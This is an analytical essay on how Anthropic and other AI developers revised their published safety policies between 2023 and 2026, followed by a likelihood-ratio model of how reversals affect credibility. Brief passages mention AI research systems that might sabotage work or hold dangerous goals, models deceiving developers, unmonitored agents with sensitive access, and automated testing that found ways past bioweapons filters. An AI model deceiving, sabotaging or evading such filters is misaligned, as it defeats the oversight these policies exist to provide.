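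The most important change was to the escape clause. Under the new wording, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the total risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and to press the US government for regulation. The clause now covered the behaviour of commercial competitors, which is far more likely to trigger it than a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe. It also relied on a version of an argument that Anthropic had rejected a year earlier, that a dangerous model matters less when others have already built one.

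### The ASL-4 promise and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. Its 2023 policy required it to have defined ASL-4 by then. On the day of the release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped this promise.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the revision of October 2024. That revision, version 2.0, explains part of the change, because in it Anthropic promised only to add the ASL-4 capability thresholds and to check any ASL-3 model against them before deployment. But according to the changelog, Anthropic decided to abandon the original promise in version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before the release. The company explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in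 levels, so a rule about defining the next level added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Obsolete later updated its article to note that Anthropic had discussed the removal in a redline, a marked-up copy showing the changes, linked from the company's page of past versions. On the page itself, however, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the old one. A reader had to open the redline to find out that the company had withdrawn anything.

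After publication, Anthropic also told Obsolete that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which are tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds. So Anthropic had done roughly half of what it originally promised. Outsiders could have used tests fixed in advance to check the company's release-day announcement that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 safeguards.

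Anthropic made a second change even closer to the release. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.0 had covered Anthropic's own employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A new footnote in version 2.2 excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. It exempted every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who had persistent access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

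The company reasoned that a biological catastrophe would most likely involve many people using an unguarded model, and that a way around the filters would give them such a model more easily than a theft would. For AI systems that automate research, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the system itself. Both points are plausible, but a stolen model has no filters, and a thief can pass it on.

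The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic changed the wording eight days before releasing Opus 4, when an opportunistic company would be most tempted to decide that a requirement was unnecessary. If Anthropic had kept the old wording and failed to meet it, the policy would have required it to find equivalent interim measures or hold the model back. There is no public evidence that it would have failed, but the company would have been easier to believe if it had found the flaw six months earlier.

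The same release provides the best evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the bioweapons threshold, but because it could not rule this out, its own rules required it to act as though the model had. It filtered users' questions and the model's answers, and it paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters. It had also estimated that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would occupy 5 to 10% of its employees. That is a real cost paid over time, even if Anthropic (2026) later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable.

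Anthropic defended its revisions in general by saying that its board had to approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. Obsolete pointed out that the trust had been due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, and that the company's website still listed only four directors in May 2025.

### The rewrite of February 2026

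As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic divided the new policy into what it would do regardless of its competitors and what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

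Most of the demanding requirements for future models moved to the second list. For example, if AI systems become able to automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue strongly that even states could not steal their models, malicious employees could not misuse them, and the systems have not acquired dangerous goals. It expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to run security research projects, monitor its internal work more closely, improve testing and publish reports. The company "broadly" expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee how safe such systems would be.

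Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as a unilateral promise. It will maintain or improve them for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help expert teams create new ones, it will extend protections at least as strong to more uses. It dropped the fixed lists of controls planned for ASL-4 and above because it had come to find them too rigid.

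Three commitments about competitors replaced the general promise to pause:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
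- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two commitments leave a large gap. Suppose three companies are close to building a highly capable model and one of them has weak safeguards. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and neither does the second, because not every competitor is careful. Anthropic may then proceed without the safeguards it recommends to everyone. This scenario is fairly likely, and in 2023 the company would have been bound to pause.

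The burden of proof also seems to have moved. Before 2026, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Under version 3.0, a model counts as highly capable if the company determines that it is. This change matters most when the evidence is unclear. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risk of misaligned models, which Anthropic was already preparing, so the rewrite did not let the company avoid an immediate pause.

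In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were ambiguous, because models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge and still leave people unsure whether they were dangerous. Second, the US government had shifted its focus from safety rules to competitiveness. Third, the safeguards Anthropic had imagined for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND described the fifth of its own security levels as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if only careful companies paused, careless ones would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not arisen yet.

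The company also said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The pause commitment would then have stayed in the policy but meant nothing in practice. With an open withdrawal, outsiders at least know that the commitment no longer applies, though people disagree about whether withdrawing it broke a promise.

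In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report explaining what its models can do, what protects against misuse, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that others are building equally dangerous models, it must say so and get approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It must commission an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits too much to be properly assessed. Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require an outside review.

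The blogger Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. That is close to right about future dangers but too strong about present ones, since the ASL-3 protections are still required. Anthropic's risk reports also have some value. The August 2026 edition, which Zvi discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes a section on an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, which a company would not publish to look good.

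### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy again in April (twice), May and July 2026. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company may pause even when nothing in the policy requires it. That is true of any company, so the statement gives outsiders nothing more to rely on. Version 3.2 tightened the rules by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

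Version 3.3 of Anthropic's scaling policy changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February wording applied to models that could "significantly help" expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May wording requires a model to be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. It is hard to tell whether the higher capability requirement or the lower harm requirement will matter more in practice.

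In version 3.4, dated 8 July, Anthropic redefined the threshold for automating AI research, its third attempt of the year. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. It would not count if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere and kept progress level, however much they contributed. The company acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

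The definition of "highly capable" depends on this, as do the outside reviews and the two commitments to delay, so a stricter definition postpones all of them. Version 3.4 also made smaller changes, some strengthening the policy and others weakening it. Anthropic must now disclose when it has removed something from a public Risk Report, but it only has to show the full report to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it.

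### What became of the Roadmap goals?

The other new element of version 3.0 was the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments. It may change them, but says it will strive to avoid making them less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. It logs each change on the Roadmap page and archives the old wording in *Previous goals*. The results up to 19 October 2026 were as follows.

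| Goal | Original target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| First phase of a trial of isolated computer networks | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
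| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Internal testing that beats outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Systematic checks that Claude follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Automated investigation of attacks; monitoring of all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with data-centre goals added |

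The testing goal has the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways past its bioweapons filters and compared its results with the best attempts by people competing for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. Each round took the system one or two days, while the human testers had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the details.

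Anthropic counted a document it had issued in June (Anthropic, 2026) as meeting the policy goal. The document set out obligations for AI developers and public investments in resilience. The data-retention report led to no further goal. The original wording allowed this as long as Anthropic announced the decision.

The constitution goal is the closest thing to a failure. Claude's constitution is a public document describing how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The company had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution and to test thoroughly whether its own methods would catch a misaligned model. It ran the data check but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed, which is a decent reason to stop. It also tested its methods, "though not as extensively as we had intended", and gave no reason for the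 shortfall. It retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline.

Anthropic had already loosened another part of that goal in July. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the version used internally. After what it called a clarification, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which may be months after the internal change.

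The Roadmap is a weak restraint because Anthropic can move or retire a goal without breaking any rule. Anthropic moved the network deadline ten days before it was due, saying that other security work was more urgent. The Roadmap is still a better source of evidence than most of what AI companies have offered, because anyone can compare the February wording with Anthropic's own account of the October outcome. With OpenAI's compute pledge, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was on schedule.

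### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Anthropic credits its first policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would keep developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

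OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion under it and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave. It moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with some kinds of autonomy, into a group of research categories with less formal requirements. It still tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium ratings, which had not triggered any safeguards of their own. It tightened some procedures too, for example by requiring written reports on whether its safeguards were good enough.

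The new escape clause attracted the most attention. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

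Critics treated OpenAI's April 2025 clause as a sharp retreat, but Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier, and Anthropic's was looser in one respect. OpenAI's clause applied only after a rival had released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's could apply when a rival was about to build one. OpenAI's April 2025 text is also stricter on this point than Anthropic's 2026 policy, because OpenAI kept a rule that bound it whatever others did, with an exception, while Anthropic removed the rule.

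But a strict policy is worth less if the testing behind it is rushed. Obsolete cited a Financial Times report from the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A company can do this without editing its policy, so comparing versions of the policy will not reveal it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The revision was more demanding in some ways, as it recommended a security level for each dangerous capability and introduced a procedure for models that might deceive their developers. But the company also wrote that some of its safeguards should be read as recommendations for the whole industry, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. A year later, Anthropic based its new policy on the same distinction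 between what it would do itself and what it recommended for the industry. Google DeepMind's change received far less attention, probably because the company had never made a pause central to its framework.

Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended its safety reviews to some models used only internally. According to Obsolete, however, the company had released its flagship model earlier that year, weeks before publishing a safety report, and the report that appeared in April lacked detail.

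Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote their policies later, after promising at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the company would stop development of a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" works much like an escape clause, because once a rival's model can do the same damage, Meta's is no longer unique and the company could continue development without announcing an exception.

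xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said that a finished version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline and published in August. One of its conditions for releasing a model was that the model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A company with a threshold like that has little reason to weaken it.

### Counting the changes

The industry's retreat is hard to reduce to a single figure, because even one company's record is hard to count. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. At least six revisions loosened something (versions 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.4), and at least five tightened something, including four of those six. The similar totals are misleading because the removal of the general pause commitment in version 3.0 outweighs all the small improvements to reporting and review.

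Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all began with policies about their own models. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three added wording that let them do less if competitors did less. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless developer could allow all of them to do so without breaking their published rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares more companies, combining evidence on a set of indicators with grades and an independent review panel. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it is not neutral on pause commitments. Its grades also don't show which companies have weakened their policies, because a company that weakens a strong policy can still deserve a better grade than one that never had a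 strong policy.

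## How much should a later reversal discount the earlier act?

An observer who thought better of Anthropic in 2023 for its promise to pause had to decide in February 2026 how much of that credit to take back. The observer can also use likelihood ratios for this, multiplying the ratio for adopting the restraint by the ratio for reversing it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 200 AI companies, 100 are sincere and 100 are opportunist. Each can promise not to release any model until outside testers have examined it. If 90 of the sincere companies and 30 of the opportunists make the promise, 75% of the companies that promise are sincere, compared with 50% of all 200.

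Later, the promise starts to constrain the companies, because each has a profitable model ready and the testers need another three months. Each opportunist reverses with probability 0.9, so 27 of the 30 opportunists drop the promise. An observer's conclusion from a reversal should then depend on how many sincere companies also reverse.

A sincere company might have decent reasons to reverse. The testers may turn out to be incompetent, or a careless rival may be about to release something worse. Suppose a sincere company reverses with probability 0.4. Then 36 of the 90 sincere companies reverse, along with 27 opportunists, so 36 of the 63 companies that reverse, or 57%, are sincere. The reversal lowers the probability that the company is sincere from 75% to 57%, which is still above the initial 50%.

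The same calculation in odds is:

odds after reversal = starting odds × P(adopt | sincere) / P(adopt | opportunist) × P(reverse | sincere) / P(reverse | opportunist)

With the numbers above, that is 1 × (0.9 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.9) = 1.33, or 57%. (The reversal probabilities apply only to companies that adopted the restraint.)

The result changes a great deal with the probability that a sincere company would reverse:

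| Probability that a sincere company reverses | Belief after a reversal | Belief if the company keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 96% |
| 0 | 0% | 97% |

If sincere companies reverse with probability 0.9, they do so as often as opportunists, and a reversal is no evidence either way. If that probability is 0.1, reversals come mostly from opportunists, and belief that the company was sincere drops to 25%.

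Adoption and reversal cancel exactly at 0.3, where 27 sincere companies and 27 opportunists reverse. In general, the break-even is the point at which the two ratios multiply to 1:

P(reverse | sincere) = P(reverse | opportunist) × P(adopt | opportunist) / P(adopt | sincere) = 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.3

The break-even rate is the same whatever the starting belief. Someone who began at 20% rather than 50% would also end up back where they began if sincere companies reversed three times in ten. The rate is lower when the original act is stronger evidence of sincerity. If only 10 of the 100 opportunists would have made the promise, it would fall to 0.1, and the company could still look more sincere than it did at the start even if sincere companies rarely reversed.

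### Companies that never promised

Of the 200 companies, 80 never made the promise, and only 10 of those 80 are sincere. A company that never promised therefore has a 12.5% chance of being sincere. If only one in ten sincere companies would reverse, a company that promised and then reversed has a 25% chance, twice as high.

Critics of a reversal often run two claims together here. A company at 25% looks worse than it did before it promised anything, when it stood at 50%. It does not look worse than a company that had the same opportunity and never promised. For that to happen in this example, fewer than about 4% of sincere companies would have to reverse. (This concerns belief about motives only. A broken promise can also harm people who relied on it, such as an engineer who took a job because of it, and a company that promised nothing did no such harm.)

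The 12.5% figure depends on nearly all sincere companies being willing to promise. That may not hold if observers treat every reversal as proof of bad faith. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) analyses a related problem with advisers. An honest adviser has a reason to avoid giving advice that a biased one would also give, because she wants people to listen to her next time. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information.

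A sincere company could face the same pressure and might keep a rule it now considers pointless, because dropping it would make the company look like an opportunist. It might also decline to make promises about a future it can't predict. If only 50 of the 100 sincere companies promised, a promise would raise belief in a company's sincerity to 62.5% instead of 75%, and silence would lower it only to 42%. Harsh treatment of reversals therefore also makes it harder for observers to tell which companies are sincere, although it deters some opportunists from promising.

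### Why most of the information arrives late

If sincere companies reverse with probability 0.4, 54 of them keep the promise when it binds, compared with 3 opportunists. The probability that a company is sincere rises from 75% to about 95% if it keeps the promise. The likelihood ratio for keeping the promise is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, twice the ratio for making it.

Sincere and insincere companies behave alike until a pledge requires them to give something up, so the time a pledge lasts before then adds very little evidence of sincerity. Google's weapons pledge stood for more than six years, but most of its value as evidence came from the few occasions when the company gave up work.

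Even a costly test can be uninformative if an opportunist has enough to gain by passing it. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one market after another. An ordinary, or "weak", chain loses money by fighting a competitor and would do better to share the market. But competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it gains from fighting. The weak chain exploits this doubt by fighting early challengers to deter later ones.

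In their numerical example, competitors start out believing there is a one-in-ten chance that the chain is strong. Even a weak chain would fight any challenger until the last four markets. Before then, competitors would learn nothing from seeing a fight, because both kinds of chain would fight.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives a political version that is easier to follow. A board has to fill a post for five terms. It can appoint a safe but mediocre candidate or a more effective one who has a one-in-three chance of sharing the board's aims. If the more effective candidate does not share them, he still follows the board's preferred policy for the first three terms. In the fourth, he either follows it or abandons it, with equal probability. In the fifth, he does what he wanted all along.

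The board's belief stays at one in three through the three good terms. It rises to one in two only if he behaves well in the fourth, when an opportunist might not. The board still got three terms of good work. Similarly, a restraint can protect the public for years while the public learns hardly anything from it about the company's motives.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies relationships in which one side cannot see the other's motives. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, but sometimes a party gains more by exploiting that reputation than by keeping it. For an AI company, that would be when a restraint kept it from something it valued more than being believed.

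The 0.9 chance of reversal in the worked example therefore applies to a large test. At an earlier test, when the company had less to give up, an opportunist with a lot of future business to protect might reverse only half the time. Keeping the promise then would raise belief in the company's sincerity from 75% to 78%, not to 95%. An observer should consider both how much the company gave up and how much it still expected to gain from its reputation.

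Kreps and Wilson treat a single lapse as proof of weakness, as in the bottom row of the table above, because a strong chain store in their model never gives in. They admit that reputation in their model is easily destroyed, and suggest that this fragility is part of what makes it powerful. But their assumption is too strict for most AI restraints, because a company can sincerely care about safety and still discover that it wrote a bad rule.

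### What the company paid at the start

When a company withdraws a safety restraint, the reversal multiplies the odds that the company was sincere by a new likelihood ratio. The ratio from the earlier act doesn't change, so whatever the company had already given up for the restraint is still equally strong evidence of sincerity.

Suppose a company that promised outside testing had to sink a large cost into it, such as prepaying the testers for several years, and only 10 of the 100 opportunists were willing to pay. Adoption would raise the belief that a company is sincere to 90%. If sincere companies reversed with probability 0.4, a later reversal would lower that belief to 80%.

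If the promise required no sacrifice up front, and opportunists expected to abandon it before any penalty applied, eighty of them might adopt it. Adoption would then raise belief in a company's sincerity only to 53%, and the same reversal would lower it to 33%. The companies behaved identically in both cases once the promise began to constrain them, so the whole gap between 80% and 33% comes from what they gave up at the beginning. Google's weapons pledge, which meant giving up future work, resembles the promise that required an early sacrifice, and OpenAI's military ban resembles the one that did not.

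But sometimes the reversal, or something that comes out with it, shows that the original sacrifice was smaller than it looked. For example, the company may have turned down a contract it had no chance of winning. The observer should then correct the first ratio as well as apply the second.

Escape clauses also change the first ratio. Suppose the company may skip outside testing if a competitor has already released an equally capable model. The promise is then less risky, so 60 opportunists make it instead of 30, and adoption raises belief in the company's sincerity only to 60%. When a competitor does release such a model, suppose 7 in 10 sincere companies and 9 in 10 opportunists use the clause. Belief that a company using it is sincere falls to 54%.

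That is a drop of 6 points, compared with 18 for the reversal in the main example, and the final estimate is nearly the same. An observer who had missed the clause would have started at 75% and been much more disappointed.

### Giving up a restraint in pieces

An observer can discount the earlier act far too little when a company weakens a restraint gradually. Suppose the company rewords its testing promise three times, and a sincere company would make each change with probability 0.8 and an opportunist with probability 0.9. An observer who starts out 75% confident that the company is sincere and updates on each change separately ends at 68%. But the three changes together might leave nothing of the promise. If a sincere company would have withdrawn it outright with probability 0.1 and an opportunist with probability 0.9, the observer's confidence should fall to 25%.

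Benabou and Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, found a similar weakness in how people learn about financial insiders and market gurus. Honest insiders are sometimes wrong because their private information is noisy, so a bad tip does not prove that someone lied. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

Scaling policies rely on technical judgements, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company redefined a threshold because the old one was confused or because a new model was about to cross it. Comparing each new version with the original, not just with the previous one, solves part of this problem. But a company whose changes really were unrelated corrections will look worse than it deserves.

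### When the company itself changes

So far we have assumed that each company's motives stayed the same. Patell and Guest's type shift problem arises when motives change, for instance because new leaders, investors or staff arrive.

Suppose each sincere company has a 20% chance of turning opportunist between the promise and the binding moment. Of the 90 sincere companies that promised, 18 turn, which leaves 72 sincere companies out of 120. The probability that a company is sincere therefore falls from 75% to 60%, even though no company has reversed anything. A 5% chance of each opportunist turning sincere would add back only about one percentage point.

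The promise is still as good evidence as ever about the company that made it, but it is now weaker evidence about the company today, and a reversal widens this gap. If each sincere company has a 20% chance of turning opportunist, and those that turn reverse as often as other opportunists, about 72 of the 120 companies reverse. About 29 of these are still sincere, 16 used to be, and 27 never were. A company that reversed therefore has a 40% probability of being sincere today and a 62.5% probability of having been sincere when it made the promise.

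When motives were assumed to be fixed, both figures were 57%. Allowing motives to change makes the company look less sincere now and more sincere in the past. It is therefore harder to support the claim that the company never meant it than the claim that it doesn't mean it now, and only the second claim matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the company next year.

*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models reputation when a government's motives can change. Households decide whether to produce goods, knowing that a trustworthy government will tax them lightly and an opportunistic one may confiscate everything. In each period, a government of one type may replace the other without households seeing it.

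In Phelan's model, when a government confiscates, households learn for certain that it is opportunist. Trust would be gone for good if motives never changed, but it returns gradually because a trustworthy government may since have taken over. An opportunist that has lost households' trust behaves well in some periods and betrays them in others, unpredictably. It can't be certain to betray them, because a single good period would then convince households that a new government had arrived, and the opportunist would want to behave well to fool them. It can't be certain to behave well either, because betrayal would then carry no penalty. Once trust has fully recovered, any opportunist still in office betrays it immediately.

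A government that betrayed people recently is therefore more likely to do it again than one that hasn't for a long time, and the same is probably true of companies. But households in Phelan's model never see the government change, whereas outsiders can see that a company has a new chief executive, so they can reasonably give it more of a fresh start than if the people who dropped the restraint were still in charge. A change of mind, like the one that may have happened at Google, is harder to observe.

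### Later promises, and promises by other companies

A reversal can also make future promises weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose a company drops its testing promise, and its engineers stay, its customers renew and no regulator takes an interest. Opportunists throughout the industry now see that they can abandon such promises without penalty, and 80 of the 100 would make the next one. Since 90 sincere companies would make it too, an observer who started at even odds would put the chance that a company making the promise is sincere at only 53%. Before the reversal, the chance would have been 75%.

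Keeping the promise would still be evidence of sincerity. If 54 sincere companies and 8 opportunists kept it when it began to constrain them, the probability that any one of those companies was sincere would rise to 87%. In an industry where companies can easily reverse a promise, outsiders learn almost nothing from the announcement and have to wait to see whether the company keeps its promise under pressure.

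A reversal can also make later promises more credible. If the company lost half its research staff after the reversal, opportunists would become more careful, and perhaps only 10 would make the next promise. A new promise would then raise belief to 90%. So the effect on other companies' promises depends more on how people respond to the reversal than on the reversal itself.

A reversal might also make observers think that fewer AI companies are sincere than they had assumed. This effect is probably much smaller, because one company is a small sample. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that 70% or 30% of AI companies are sincere. When one company makes the promise, the observer's confidence that a rival that has done nothing is sincere rises from 50% to 54%. If the first company reverses, that confidence falls to 51% when sincere companies reverse with probability 0.4, and to 46%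 when they reverse with probability 0.1.

How far suspicion should spread also depends on what outsiders can see. Tirole (1993) pointed out in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* that a group's reputation matters only when people observe its members' individual records imperfectly. People who could see those records in full would not need to consult the group's, and members whose records were completely hidden would have no reason to behave well.

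In Tirole's model of corruption, a temporary rise in the rewards of cheating can leave a society permanently corrupt. People who have cheated once have already damaged their reputations, so they have less reason to stop. Newcomers have clean records, but others cannot distinguish them from older members and distrust them too. Honesty then brings newcomers too little benefit, so they also cheat and the distrust continues.

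The permanent part of this probably does not carry over to AI companies, because there are few of them and everyone knows their names and roughly how old they are. Outsiders can read a company's published policy and compare versions, so a rival's withdrawal gives them little reason to distrust a company that has kept a similar rule under pressure. But they can't see how much compute a company spends on safety research or how long its testers really had. When one company breaks a promise about these things, confidence in the others should fall more, and a new company with no record will suffer the most.

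A reversal should raise less suspicion about other companies when its cause was peculiar to one company, such as a takeover, and more when the cause was a pressure they all face. If a company drops a restraint because a competitor is about to overtake it, every company with a competitor faces the same temptation.

### Which numbers nobody can measure

No dataset records AI companies' true motives, so nobody can count how often sincere and insincere companies adopt or reverse restraints. There are only about half a dozen leading companies, and they watch one another. Three of them added similar wording about competitors to their scaling policies within seven months, so those changes can't be treated as three independent observations.

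The probability that an opportunist would have adopted the restraint depends on what the company privately expected to gain and lose. Outsiders can estimate some of the losses, such as the value of a refused contract or the length of a delayed release. A large known loss is a good reason to think the probability was low. The gains in recruitment and goodwill are much harder to estimate, even for the company.

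The probability that a sincere company would reverse is the most disputed input and affects the result most. In the table above, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the belief, after a reversal, that the company was sincere from 25% to 75%. This probability depends on how good the reasons for reversing were, and the company chooses which reasons to publish. People who defend a reversal and people who condemn it may disagree only on this number.

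Outsiders can partly see changes of motive, because companies announce new chief executives and large investors. But nobody knows how often such changes turn a sincere company into an opportunistic one, and the 20% in the example could as easily be 5% or 50%.

Kreps and Wilson found that small changes in players' initial beliefs can greatly alter the result of a game. They also wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one" to choose those beliefs. Two observers can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about a company because one of them distrusted it from the beginning.

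A calculation for a real company should therefore use ranges. Suppose an observer puts the ratio for adopting a restraint between 1.5 and 4, and the ratio for reversing it between 0.2 and 0.8. Starting from even odds, they should arrive at a probability of sincerity between 23% and 76%. Better information about the original cost would narrow this range somewhat. If the observer could settle on a reversal ratio of 0.4, perhaps because the company had published convincing reasons or conspicuously failed to, the range would shrink to between 38% and 62%.

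## How do people react when a commitment is withdrawn?

A promise deters opportunists only if people react badly when a company withdraws it. Almost nobody has measured such reactions to AI companies. The best evidence concerns American presidents who make a public commitment in a crisis and then do the opposite. For nearly twenty years, political scientists have used survey experiments to measure how much the public penalizes these presidents, a penalty they call the audience cost.

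### Presidents who go back on their word

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of how people react when a leader backs down from a threat, using experiments inside public opinion surveys. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. The United States did not intervene in either version, so any difference in approval of the president came from the empty threat.

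*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which later built on the design, reports that difference as 16 percentage points. Tomz found a penalty for backing down under a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further first. When respondents who disapproved were asked why, 72% cited the president saying one thing and doing another. Most worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

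Levy and colleagues also studied a president who promises to keep troops out of a conflict and then sends them. This case is closer to an AI safety restraint than a threat of war is, because the president, like Google in its weapons pledge, promises not to do something. In the summer of 2014, the researchers recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of the story. In two versions, the president changed course after receiving new information.

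| What the president said and did | Approval | Approval when new information prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, stayed out | 51% | |
| Promised to stay out, sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| Threatened to send troops, sent them | 53% | |
| Threatened to send troops, stayed out | 29% | 65% |

In comparisons between presidents who ended up doing the same thing, the penalty was 22 points for an empty threat and 12 points for a broken promise to stay out. So people penalise a leader for dropping a restraint, but only about half as much as for failing to carry out a threat.

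Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Respondents were somewhat more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who sent troops after promising not to had learned something new. They may also have understood "stay out" as "stay out for now", whereas the threat was tied to a specific event. If the wording matters, a company that drops a rule with explicit conditions, such as "no release until outside testers have finished", should expect a stronger reaction than one that drops a general statement of intent.

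The researchers also found that after a broken promise to stay out, the share of respondents who called the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, and opinions of the country's reputation hardly changed. But the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after an empty threat. A company that draws little criticism for a reversal may therefore still find that people doubt its next promise.

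The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the national population, though results looked similar within subgroups. Respondents also judged a short story about an unnamed country, and the story ended before it was clear whether the president's decision had worked.

### What a good reason is worth

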